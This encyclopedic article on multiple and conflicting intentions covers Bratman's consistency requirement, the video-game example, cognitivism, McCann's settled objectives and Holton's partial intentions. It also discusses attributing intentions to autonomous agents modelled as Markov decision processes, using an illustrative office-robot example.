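# Multiple and conflicting intentions in autonomous agents

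## What an intention is and what makes two intentions conflict

An intention is a commitment to an act or an outcome that guides what an agent, either a person or a machine that chooses its own actions, does and plans. Most agents have many intentions at a time, and most of these are compatible. For example, someone can intend to buy bread, to phone a sister on the way to the shop, and to finish a novel by the end of the month. Two intentions conflict when an agent cannot carry out both, or can do so only by doing worse at each. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over whether an agent with conflicting intentions must be irrational. Computer scientists deal with such conflicts when they build a machine with several goals, or when they try to work out after an accident which goals a machine was pursuing.

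People use the word "intention" in three ways. A woman who plans to write to a friend tomorrow has an intention for the future. If she is typing now in order to apologise to him, apologising is the intention with which she types. She is also typing intentionally, which she would not be if her elbow had landed on the keyboard. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, began from these three uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents finding what unites them as the main task of the field. Anscombe took intentional action as the basic case. Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, started from intentions for the future, because he regarded intentions as parts of the plans people use to coordinate what they do over time. His starting point suits the study of conflict because commitments most often conflict within plans.

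An agent commonly has several intentions in a single action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water, and pumps to replenish the supply of a house. These intentions don't conflict, because each serves the next. In Anscombe's version, the man also knows that someone has poisoned the water, but says he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he poisons the household intentionally even though he never intended the harm. An agent can therefore foresee and accept a harm without intending it, which matters whenever pursuing one goal damages another.

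### Desire and prediction

Anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, at least in the minimal sense of being motivated to do it. But a person can want to do something without intending to, like an employee who wants to scream at her boss but has firmly decided not to.

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how ordinary speakers distinguish the two. They collected sentences from newspapers and magazines and found that what follows "intend", "plan" or "decide" concerned the person who holds the attitude in 98 percent of cases, against 63 percent for "want", "wish" and "hope". A woman can want her husband to fetch the child from the airport, but it is odd to say that she intends him to. They also gave students sentences with the verb missing. When a clause about Carl making a large charity donation came as the upshot of his reasons ("so he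 ___ to make a large charity donation"), 97 percent chose a verb of intention. When the same clause continued with the remark that he didn't know much about charities, 43 percent did. The questionnaire answers came from undergraduates, and Malle and Knobe set aside the question of what the two mental states really are. Still, the pattern fits their account of how a desire to act becomes an intention, in which the person must first ask whether she is able to do the thing and weigh the desire against other things she wants.

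This helps to explain why a clash of intentions seems worse than a clash of desires. Bratman's example is a person who wants to play basketball and finish a paper today, but knows there is no time for both. There is nothing wrong with wanting both, but Bratman thinks the person is open to criticism if he *intends* both, because he has then settled on doing two things he knows he cannot both do.

*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, rather than a separate kind of state. This view makes it harder to explain why the basketball player's intentions are worse than his desires. Because his intentions consist partly of desires, the fault would have to lie in the beliefs or in how the pairs fit together.

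Intentions also differ from predictions, though the same words can express either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who hasn't revised may say this as a prediction, while one who wants to spite his parents may say it to express an intention. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. The first student would offer evidence, such as his marks so far, while the second would answer the question "Why?" with a reason for failing.

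Intentions also differ from beliefs in what needs correcting when they don't match what happens. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. Suppose the shopper has written "butter" but comes home with margarine. If the detective's list also has "butter" on it, the detective has made a false record and should correct it. The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because the mistake is in what he did. Intending to do something also doesn't require confidence that you will do it. Someone can intend to post the bills on the way to work while knowing that he is forgetful and may well not do it, although some philosophers deny this and say that he intends only to try.

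### Kinds of conflict

Two intentions conflict most plainly when their contents contradict each other. A man who intends to spend all of Saturday at home and also intends to spend Saturday morning at the market cannot do both, whatever his circumstances. Bratman calls a set of intentions *weakly consistent* when the agent could combine them all into one plan without this sort of contradiction.

The intentions to play basketball and to finish the paper pass that test. Doing both on the same day is not contradictory, and a faster writer might manage both. They conflict only given what the player believes about his day. Bratman calls intentions *strongly consistent* when a single plan containing them all could be carried out with the agent's beliefs being true. Strong consistency therefore depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the player wrongly thinks the paper needs only an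 hour, his intentions are strongly consistent, but one of them will fail. If he wrongly thinks it needs all day, they conflict even though he could have done both. Doubt alone does not create this kind of conflict, because an agent can think joint success is unlikely and still regard it as possible.

Many everyday conflicts are milder than this. A student intends to pass chemistry and history in the same week, and studying for one leaves less time for the other, though she may well pass both. Her intentions compete for time, as others compete for money or fuel, and the degree of competition depends on how much time she has. She would hardly notice it with a month to revise, but if she had only one evening, she might come to believe that she can't pass both. Her intentions would then conflict in the way that basketball and the paper do.

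Two intentions can also conflict over what to do next when no single action is best for both, even if both can be fulfilled and the agent believes they can. Suppose a traveller intends to catch the last train and to say goodbye to a friend who is running late. Leaving now gives her the best chance of catching the train, while waiting as long as it takes gives her the best chance of saying goodbye. Leaving in ten minutes gives her a fair chance of doing both, but it is not the best choice for either.

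Two intentions can conflict in the other ways without conflicting in this last one. The student's subjects compete for her time all week, yet a proper night's sleep may be the best thing she can do for both tonight. Similarly, suppose a raffle ticket can win a bicycle or a watch, but not both. A man who sets out to win each prize cannot succeed at both, but buying the ticket is the best move for either aim. Whether two aims can succeed together is a separate question from whether one action is best for both, and much of the philosophical dispute is about which question matters.

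A conflict of intentions requires at least two intentions held at the same time, which some apparent conflicts lack. A woman who intends on Monday to take a job and on Tuesday to refuse it has changed her mind, and never held both intentions at once. She may have another fault if she drops her plans too readily, since intentions are useful for planning partly because they normally resist reconsideration. A smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on has only one intention, which goes against his own judgement about what is best.

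### Describing an agent from outside

Computer scientists usually describe an agent's choices with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of states, actions and the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state.

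In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) built such a model of a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. Each state consists of the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, how slippery the road is, and whether a parked truck blocks the view. Even for this small scene, the model has about 120,000 states. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. On a dry road, braking randomly reduces its speed by one or two metres per second. On a slippery road, braking may have no effect.

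A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states the agent never reaches. It therefore contains more than a record of what the agent did. Given the model and the policy, an analyst can calculate the probability that the agent will reach any specified outcome, such as a collision.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by a given standard, usually the agent's own. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utilities allow trade-offs, because a large enough gain on one side makes up for a loss on the other. An intention is a commitment, and philosophers dispute whether an agent may trade one commitment against another in this way.

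None of these definitions refers to intention, so it has to be found elsewhere. Some agents have an explicit list of intentions in their code, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues consider it easy to tell what such an agent intends by reading the list. An agent that has learned its behaviour by trial and error usually has no such list, so an analyst has to *attribute* intentions to it by inferring them from its policy or from a record of its behaviour. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do this by comparing the policy with the best and worst possible policies for reaching an outcome. They call this measure the intention-quotient, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates it for outcomes written as logical formulas. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find incomplete evidence of intention, partly because one can't tell from a policy what the agent believes. For example, a car that steers towards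 a pedestrian because its sensors have mistaken him for a shadow may behave exactly like a car that is aiming at him.

### A robot with two tasks

Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel in time (A) and reach its charger in time (B). At the start, it chooses one of three routes. Each route comes with fixed rules for what to do along the way, so the robot has three policies.

On the direct route, the robot heads for the recipient's office. Nine times in ten the door is open and the robot delivers the parcel, but then it has no time left to get to the charger. One time in ten the door is shut, and the robot turns back and reaches the charger in time. On the charger-first route, the robot usually gets to the charger but is then too late with the parcel. If something blocks the way to the charger, it delivers the parcel instead. The middle route runs along a busy corridor that passes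 both places. The robot usually manages both tasks if the corridor is clear and neither if a crowd holds it up. The numbers are made up.

| Route | A: parcel in time | B: charger in time | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Charger-first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. The chance of at least one success is the chance of A plus the chance of B minus the chance of both. For the middle route, this is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.65, so the chance of neither is 0.35.

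Which route is best depends on how outcomes are valued. If each task is worth 1, the middle route is best, with an expected utility of 1.2 against 1 for both the direct and charger-first routes. If the parcel is worth 2 and the charger 1, the direct route is best, with 1.9 against 1.8 for the middle route. These two routes are equal when the parcel is worth five thirds as much as the charge. If all that matters is completing at least one task, the middle route is the worst, because the other two guarantee that one gets done.

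Suppose that the robot intends both A and B and knows the table. The contents of its intentions don't contradict each other, and they don't conflict with its beliefs either, because it knows that it has a 0.55 chance of achieving both by the middle route. They do compete for time, as the direct and charger-first routes show. Also, no single action is best for each of them. The direct route is best for the parcel, charger-first is best for the charger, and the middle route, the only one that can achieve both, is best for neither. Assigning utilities and choosing the route with the highest total doesn't remove this last conflict, because a robot on the middle route has still given up a third of its best chance of delivering the parcel.

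The conclusion about belief would change if the robot's map left out the busy corridor. The robot would know of only two routes, neither of which ever achieves both tasks, so its two intentions would conflict in the same way as basketball and the paper, even though the building and the true chances had not changed.

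## The case for requiring consistent intentions

The robot with the incomplete map intends to deliver its parcel and to reach its charger, but it believes it can't do both. This isn't obviously a fault, since the robot will still take one of its two routes and complete one of its tasks, as it would have with a single intention. The best-known argument that such a pair of intentions is irrational is Bratman's, which starts from what intentions are useful for.

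### Why agents plan ahead

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people need to decide some things in advance. Their time and attention are limited, so they often can't think a decision through when the moment to act arrives. They also need to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what others are doing.

Bratman's example is his own flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He has decided to fly, and his wife can plan to meet him, but he hasn't decided how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to see an old friend then, so he rules it out without comparing its price or comfort with anything else. A cab and a bus would both leave him time for his friend, and he chooses between them on speed, convenience and cost. Bratman calls this effect of earlier intentions a *filter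 of admissibility*. It removes options incompatible with what the agent already intends, so she only has to weigh the rest. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) builds a general theory of intention, which philosophers call the planning theory, on this role of intentions in partial plans.

If an agent's intentions are inconsistent, the filter can exclude every option. Suppose Bratman intends to catch a six o'clock flight and also to have dinner in town with his friend at six. The flight excludes every option that keeps him in town, and the dinner excludes every option that gets him to the airport, so he has no admissible way to spend the early evening. The conflict also affects other people, because his wife will drive to the airport and his friend will book a table, and one of them will wait for nothing. Conflicting desires don't cause these problems, because wanting one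 thing doesn't rule out another.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman calls the ability to make coordinating plans a kind of universal means, since it helps with almost any goal. His argument is strong largely because it applies to anyone who has limited time and needs to coordinate, whether selfish or generous.

### The requirement stated exactly

The consistency requirement can be put in terms of sets. For each intention, take the set of possible courses of events in which the agent fulfils it, and call these sets I₁ to Iₙ. Let B be the set of courses of events that are compatible with her beliefs. Her intentions are strongly consistent when at least one course of events belongs to all of these sets:

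B ∩ I₁ ∩ I₂ ∩ … ∩ Iₙ ≠ ∅

Leaving out B gives weak consistency. The condition applies to all the intentions together, so checking them in pairs is not enough. For example, a man with two free hours may intend to do three one-hour errands. He has time for any two of them, but not for all three.

Bratman qualifies the requirement in two ways. He assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent, since otherwise B would be empty and no intentions could meet the requirement. He also says that intentions should be consistent "other things equal", which allows exceptions.

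Conditional intentions can be consistent even when the agent couldn't perform all the intended actions together. Bratman counts an intention to do something *if* a condition holds as realized when the condition turns out to be false. A family can therefore intend to have a picnic if it is dry and to visit a museum if it rains. Similarly, the robot with the incomplete map could intend to deliver the parcel if the office door is open and to go to the charger if it is shut. These intentions are consistent, and the robot can carry them out by taking the direct route.

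*Agglomeration* means combining separate intentions into a single intention that includes the content of each. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists it as a norm alongside consistency. *Two Faces of Intention* gives a modest version, in which an agent who rationally intends A and rationally intends B would not be irrational to intend A and B together. This implies that pairs of intentions must be consistent. Intending something you believe to be impossible is irrational, so an agent who believes she can't do both A and B can't rationally intend to do both together. By agglomeration, she can't rationally have the two separate intentions either. Desires don't combine this way. A woman may want to live in Rome and want to live in Oslo without wanting to live in both.

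Agglomeration is harder to defend when there are many intentions. Suppose a woman has forty plans for the month and is confident about each, but believes from experience that she will fail at least one of them. This belief is inconsistent with her carrying out all forty, yet both the belief and the plans seem sensible. She is like an author who believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) makes exceptions to some of his principles for such cases. His norm is therefore best understood as a strong presumption, most convincing when the agent can see which of her intentions conflict.

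Under the filter, the robot that knows all three routes and intends both tasks should also take the middle route, because its chance of doing both on the direct or charger-first route is zero, which makes those routes inadmissible. This holds even if the parcel is worth 2 and the charge 1, when the direct route has the higher expected utility. The robot could take the direct route only after giving up its intention to reach the charger or making that intention conditional. An agent that simply maximized expected utility would not need this step.

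### The two video games

Bratman used the consistency requirement to argue against what he calls the *Simple View*, the thesis that anyone who does something intentionally intended to do it. The thesis seems obvious. A woman who starts her car intentionally surely intends something, and starting the car seems to be what she intends.

His argument begins with a man playing a difficult video game in which he has to guide a missile into a target. The man doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill and in the way he was trying to. He hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. His doubt is no objection to this, because a person can intend to do something he doubts he can do.

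Now suppose the player is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he tried just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts. So if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, even though he missed it.

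Finally, suppose the machines are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets. If both missiles are about to hit, the machines shut down. The player knows this, and knows he will get a reward for hitting either target. He decides to play both games anyway, because he thinks the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

Bratman gives no figures, but a simple example shows that the player may be right to play both games. If he has a 0.3 chance of guiding each missile onto its target, and the two attempts are independent, playing one game gives him a 0.3 chance of the reward. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one missile is on course, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance of a shutdown is only 0.09. In general, if his chance in each game is p, playing both is better when 2p(1 − p) is greater than p, which holds whenever p is between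 zero and one half. So when the games are hard, it makes sense to try for both targets, even though hitting both is impossible.

Suppose he plays both and hits target 1. Bratman then argues as follows:

1. The player hit target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He stood in the same relation to target 2, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, so these intentions were inconsistent and he was irrational to have them.
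5. But he was not irrational.

Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The player tried to hit each target without intending to hit either one in particular. Bratman suggests that the player may instead have intended to try for each target, to hit each if he could, or just to hit one of the two. Hitting target 1 was then part of what Bratman calls the *motivational potential* of the player's intention, which covers whatever an agent may do intentionally while carrying out an intention.

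A defender of the Simple View might say that the consistency requirement applies only to plans for the future, not to what someone is doing now. Bratman replies that the games may be part of the player's plan for the day, so his intentions about them still have to fit with his other plans once he has started to play. We also don't hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

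Another defence is that the reward makes inconsistent intentions worthwhile. Bratman answers that the player improves his chances by *trying* for both targets, which he can do without inconsistent intentions.

Bratman's player steers each missile by watching its own target, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit it. This counts against another possible view, that he intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. That description would fit someone who fires a single gun at two targets standing close together.

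The argument takes the consistency requirement as a premise, so it can't also support the requirement. Someone who finds the Simple View more convincing could instead conclude that the player rationally has two inconsistent intentions, as Hugh McCann later argued. Bratman thinks the requirement is harder to give up than the Simple View, because coordination depends on it. He also distinguishes trying for a target from intending to hit it. A person who intends to hit target 1 won't form other intentions that he believes are incompatible with hitting it, whereas the player keeps trying for target 2. A critic may find this too convenient, since the main sign that the player lacks the intention is that he doesn't follow the norm for intentions.

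If Bratman is right, an observer can't infer what someone intends from what he does intentionally, even when he acts with skill and full attention. A person can also bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally without intending it, as in the case of the poisoned water. Bratman suggests checking whether the person is inclined to look for ways of bringing it about. A marathon runner who knows that he is wearing out his shoes has no such inclination, so he doesn't intend to wear them out. He does intend to reach the track by nine, and he works out how to get there.

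### Consistency as a matter of belief

Other philosophers accept that inconsistent intentions are irrational but think the fault is in the agent's beliefs. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes this position, *cognitivism*, as the view that the requirements of rationality apply to the beliefs connected with goals and decisions rather than directly to the goals and decisions themselves. Gilbert Harman argued in the 1970s that someone who intends to do something believes she will do it. David Velleman went further and treated an intention as a kind of belief about what one is going to do.

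On the cognitivist view, if the basketball player intends to play today, he believes that he will play. If he also intends to finish his paper today, he believes that he will finish it. Since he knows that he can't do both, his beliefs are inconsistent. Almost everyone agrees that beliefs should be consistent, so intentions need no norm of their own. Cognitivists can also cite the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that it is odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go."

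Cognitivism also rules out the Simple View. A typist may try to make ten carbon copies at once while doubting that the last sheet will be legible. If she succeeds through skill, she has made ten copies intentionally, but on the cognitivist view she didn't intend to, because she didn't believe that she would. Bratman rejects this argument because he doesn't think that intending requires such a belief.

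His counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but, like the forgetful man with bills to post, knows that he may well not. If asked, he wouldn't say either that he will stop or that he won't. He still plans to stop, and the plan can guide him as plans normally do. For example, he may bring enough money for the book and tell his family he will be late.

A cognitivist could reply that the cyclist intends only to try to stop. This reply works better for the typist, who will certainly try but may fail. The cyclist may forget to try, so he should doubt that he will try as much as he doubts that he will stop. The cognitivist can still insist that the cyclist has no intention, only a hope or a reminder to himself, but then many ordinary plans of forgetful people would not be intentions.

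Requiring a weaker belief doesn't help much. Bratman points out that if intending something required only the belief that one is more likely than not to do it, agglomeration would fail. If a woman has a 0.6 chance of finishing each of two independent jobs, she is more likely than not to finish either one, but her chance of finishing both is only 0.36. She could rationally intend to finish each job but could not intend to finish both together. If cognitivists weaken the condition further, requiring only that she not believe she will fail, conflicting intentions no longer guarantee conflicting beliefs. The short explanation depends on the strong belief that the cyclist lacks.

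Even if inconsistent intentions always came with inconsistent beliefs, the beliefs might not be what is wrong with the intentions. Besides predicting his day wrongly, the basketball player has told his friends to expect him on the court and his editor to expect the paper, and he is preparing for both. Bratman's account explains this problem more directly than an account based on beliefs does.

### Self-governance

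Cognitivism does have the advantage that inconsistent beliefs are a fault in every case, whatever their consequences. Bratman's argument from coordination shows only that a general practice of consistent planning is useful. Someone might have two conflicting intentions for ten minutes and then drop one before anybody had relied on it. No coordination has failed, so the argument doesn't explain why she was irrational during those ten minutes. Niko Kolodny and others have doubted that there is any reason to care about consistency in such a case beyond a liking for mental tidiness.

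Bratman came to agree that the usefulness of planning is not enough. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argues that an agent normally has a further reason to conform to the norm in the particular case, because she needs consistent intentions to govern herself.

*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) explains the idea in more detail. An agent governs herself when her own practical standpoint guides what she does, not when a little person in her head pulls the strings. This standpoint has to be coherent enough for there to be a clear answer to where she stands. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Metapsychology's review of Bratman's collected papers on the subject, puts this in terms of authority: some of a person's thoughts and actions "speak for" her and others don't. The basketball player has no clear position on how to spend his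 day from the moment he intends both to play and to write, even if he never acts on either intention. Whichever he does, he goes against an equally firm decision to do the other.

This is a reason to have consistent intentions, but not necessarily to carry them out. The distinction matters because if intending to do something always created a reason to do it, people could make a foolish act more reasonable just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this the *bootstrapping* objection.

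Bratman applies the same idea to decisions made at different times. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and sees no common measure for comparing the two. Suppose he decides to stay, but later decides to fight. He never has inconsistent intentions, and each decision expresses something he values. Bratman still thinks the young man governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision, because his later action does not continue his earlier plan. The loss is only partial if both decisions belong to some wider plan, such as a plan to take his loyalties seriously.

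The appeal to self-governance gives Bratman a reason to require consistent intentions even when coordination isn't at stake, but it may also imply that conflicting desires are irrational. A woman torn between two careers she wants equally also has no clear position on what to do with her life, yet few people would call her irrational. Bratman needs to explain why conflicting intentions damage self-governance in a way that conflicting desires don't. The natural answer is that intentions are supposed to settle what to do, which relies on his original account of what intentions are for.

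### What to do about a conflict

An agent who respects the filter will avoid many conflicts but still face some when her circumstances or beliefs change. Suppose Bratman's friend calls to say that she can't meet in the afternoon and is free only at six, when his flight leaves. If he accepts that he can't do both, consistency requires him to change his plans, but it doesn't determine how. He has to choose between the flight and the friend on their merits, unless he can keep both, for example by taking a later flight. He could also make one intention conditional and plan to see her if the airline delays his flight.

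Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates reconsidering an intention from revising it. In his example, someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then learns that a favourite artist will be playing near Washington. Reconsidering means reopening the question of which show to see, and she may end up keeping the original plan. If she chooses the concert, she then has to revise the rest of her plans to fit, for instance by cancelling the hotel. The case also shows that the filter that excludes options incompatible with existing plans can't be absolute. By default, it would keep her from ever considering the concert, so she needs some way to notice when a new option is good enough to reconsider her plan. For an agent with limited resources, noticing has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the filter would be pointless.

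For Bratman, whether an agent should reconsider an intention depends on what she has learned. She must reconsider if she now believes that she can't do what she intended, but normally needn't if she has merely found another reason for her plan. Many cases are less clear. Someone on her way to the theatre may find that the tickets cost more than she expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. She can still see the play, but she might now prefer not to.

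In such a case it matters whether thinking again would change her mind and whether the improvement would be worth the trouble. Reconsidering takes time and can disturb other plans that depend on the first, like a dinner booked next to the theatre. But she can't work all this out every time, because that would take as much effort as reconsidering. Bratman therefore thinks that people mostly rely on habits, and that it is reasonable not to reconsider when the habit behind it serves the person well enough in the long run. Part of the benefit is that other people will more readily make plans with someone who doesn't often change hers. So a person can reasonably carry out a plan that she would reasonably have dropped if she had stopped to think.

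Bratman thinks, however, that an agent should reconsider an intention if it is obvious to her that she would do better to, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka tests this view. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill but won't kill you. You will have the money, or know that you have failed to get it, before it is time to drink. Edward McClennen argues that you should form the intention and then drink, because people who stick to their plans in such cases get the million. Bratman disagrees. He argues that by the afternoon it will be obvious to you that you can gain nothing by drinking, so a reasonable person would not drink. Since the prize depends on being able to carry out the plan, a reasonable person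 won't win it.

He suggests that the answer may be different for someone designing a machine. This matters in practice because computer scientists have built planning software on his theory. A reflective person has to justify each act to herself as well as the habit behind it, and she can't easily ignore an overwhelming case for changing her plan. A designer only has to choose the policy that works best over the machine's lifetime. If machines that always follow through do better overall, the designer can build one that would drink the toxin.

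## Settled objectives and partial intentions

Bratman thinks that the video-game player tries to hit each target without intending to hit either. Hugh McCann thinks that the player does intend to hit both targets and is rational to do so. Richard Holton thinks that people in such situations have a special kind of intention, which doesn't need to be consistent with their other intentions in the usual way.

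### What the player has towards each target

In *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints* (1991), McCann argues that the player's attitude towards target 1 functions as an intention. The player no longer asks himself whether to go for the target. He works out how to get the missile there, corrects its course and stops once he hits it. McCann calls such an aim a settled objective.

This leaves Bratman with a dilemma, because he bases the consistency requirement on the role intentions play in guiding action and planning. If settled objectives play the same role, the requirement should apply to them too, and the player would be irrational to aim at both targets, which hardly anyone believes. If the requirement doesn't apply to settled objectives, then an attitude can play this role without having to be consistent with others of its kind, and Bratman loses his reason for thinking that intentions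 must be consistent. McCann concludes that it can be rational to have inconsistent intentions, so Bratman's argument does not refute the Simple View.

Jorge Garcia, Steven Sverdlik and Ezio Di Nucci have defended the Simple View along similar lines. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out three arguments that the player rationally intends to hit each target. The first is that trying to do something always involves intending to do it, which Bratman denies. The second is that intending something just is having it as a settled object of pursuit. The third applies the Simple View to the player, who would hit either target intentionally, so it can't be used to defend that view. The second is the hardest for Bratman to dismiss, since he also explains intentions by what they do.

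Bratman could answer that the player's aim has only some of the functions of an intention, because the player doesn't build further plans on it. Suppose hitting target 1 wins him a theatre ticket for tonight and hitting target 2 wins him a dinner at the same hour. If he intended to hit target 1, one might expect him to arrange a lift to the theatre. Instead he only keeps the evening free, which suggests that he intends to win one prize or the other. But a player with a single, very difficult target wouldn't arrange a lift either, and he does seem to intend to hit it. The main difference between the two players is that the first also aims at a second target, and McCann and Bratman disagree about whether that stops him from intending to hit target 1.

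### When intending one thing prevents another

Even if McCann is right, he has to explain why most people with inconsistent intentions seem irrational. Núñez suggests a norm McCann could use. On the usual norm, someone who intends one end should not intend another if she believes that *achieving* the second would prevent the first. Núñez's version forbids the second intention only if she believes that *intending* the second end would prevent the first.

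Philosophers have already made the same change to the norm about means. In an example by John Broome, a man intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to be awake at six. He needn't intend to wake at six, because his neighbour's donkey wakes him at that time every morning. He has to intend a means only if he believes it won't happen unless he intends it.

The player satisfies Núñez's norm. Hitting target 1 would stop him from hitting target 2, but intending to hit target 1 wouldn't, because he may well miss. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he decided to, then intending to hit it would stop him from hitting target 2, and the norm would forbid him to intend both. Núñez knows of no case that makes this norm look wrong, though he doesn't argue that it should replace the usual one.

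However, the norm is lenient towards unreliable people. Suppose a forgetful man intends to go to a dinner and to a concert at the same hour, and believes he may well not turn up to either. Since intending to go to the concert won't guarantee that he misses the dinner, the norm allows him both intentions. His hosts and his companion at the concert can still complain that he has made incompatible arrangements. Anyone who wants the norm to protect coordination, as Bratman does, needs a stricter one.

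### Holton's partial intentions

Holton developed his account in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) and in a book published the following year. In one of his examples, a tree has fallen across a man's driveway, and he plans to lever it aside with a crowbar. If that fails, he will try cutting it up with a chainsaw, then dragging it with his car, and finally calling an expensive tree company. He may have to prepare for several of these at once, for instance by borrowing a saw and phoning the company, although he will move the tree in only one way.

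Holton calls an intention *partial* when the agent also has at least one alternative intention for the same end, and he calls ordinary intentions *all-out*. A partial intention need not be half-hearted. A man who intends to try several methods of clearing his driveway may be determined to clear it and may work hard at each method. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, quotes Holton as saying that partial intentions play the same roles as other intentions. The man has narrowed many possible plans to a few, so he can stop deliberating, and he and his neighbours can plan around those few.

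Holton's definition doesn't cover conflicts between intentions that serve different ends. Playing basketball and working on the paper have different ends, and so do the office robot's tasks of delivering the parcel and recharging. His account therefore doesn't justify intending both actions in either pair while believing that they can't both succeed.

The name "partial intention" comes from a comparison with belief. Someone all-out believes that it will rain if she treats rain as the only live possibility. She partially believes it if she treats both rain and no rain as live possibilities. She then also partially believes that it won't rain, and we wouldn't call her inconsistent. In his *Bibliography*, Holton says that partial intention relates to all-out intention in much the same way, and he thinks that partial intentions need only meet the kind of consistency we expect of partial beliefs.

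Strong consistency, which all-out intentions have to meet, requires one course of events that fits the agent's beliefs (B) and fulfils all his intentions (I₁ to Iₙ). For partial intentions, it is enough that each I separately overlaps with B:

B ∩ Iₖ ≠ ∅ for each k

The man can therefore partially intend to drag the tree away and partially intend to saw it up, as long as he doesn't believe either method is bound to fail. If he is certain his car is too weak, he can't rationally even partially intend to drag the tree away.

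Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, objects that Holton has described when people have partial intentions without explaining what a partial intention is. A partial intention is supposed to explain why it is rational to have two incompatible plans for the same end, but the definition only mentions that the agent has them. Archer also questions the comparison with belief. A woman can be unsure that she will get a promotion without ever having thought about not getting it, so a partial belief doesn't require a second attitude, whereas a partial intention requires her to form a second intention. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that forming a second intention changes what kind of attitude the first one is.

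### Conditional and disjunctive readings

A simpler explanation of these cases would be that the agent has one ordinary intention with complicated content. The man with the tree might just intend to lever it, saw it, drag it *or* call the company. This disjunctive intention is consistent because he can fulfil it by doing any one of the four.

Holton's example of overdue library books shows what is wrong with this reading. The man, whom Archer calls Richard, will lose his borrowing rights unless he returns or renews his books today. He plans to drop them off on the way home from a seminar, but knows that he tends to cycle straight home, lost in thought. As a backup, he plans to renew them online. For that he needs a password that he keeps at home and his laptop, which he would otherwise leave at work. He sets off with both the books and the laptop in his bag.

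Archer thinks that, given these plans, it would be irrational for Richard to leave either the books or the laptop behind. An intention to return *or* renew the books doesn't explain why, because he could fulfil it with only one of them. Holton makes a similar point about the tree. The man phones the company because he has a partial intention to get the company to move the tree, and Holton thinks an intention to move it one way or another can't explain the call.

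The conditional reading is more promising. In his review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Carl Ginet proposes that Richard intends to return the books if he remembers and to renew them online if he doesn't. On this reading, the man with the tree intends to lever it, to saw it if levering fails, and so on. Holton objects that the first attempt isn't conditional on anything. Ginet agrees but thinks it doesn't need to be. If levering works, the conditions for the other three attempts aren't met, so the man has not failed to carry out any of his intentions.

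Archer argues that this reading reduces to the disjunctive one, because "if I don't return the books, I renew them" is logically equivalent to "I return them or I renew them". Archer thinks that if Richard also intends to return the books, he has no need to pack the laptop. But Richard knows that he may forget to return them even though he intends to. A plan for what to do if he forgets is useless unless he can carry it out then, so he needs the laptop. As Ginet points out, Richard's preparations are evidence that he has such a plan.

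Conditional intentions are less helpful for explaining cases where someone tries two methods at once. In Ginet's example, a person faces double doors that open only one way, but doesn't know which way. He pushes one door and pulls the other at the same time, so neither action depends on the failure of the other. Ginet says the person intends to push and to pull, and to get the doors open by one of these actions. This is close to Bratman's suggestion that the video-game player intends to hit one of the two targets.

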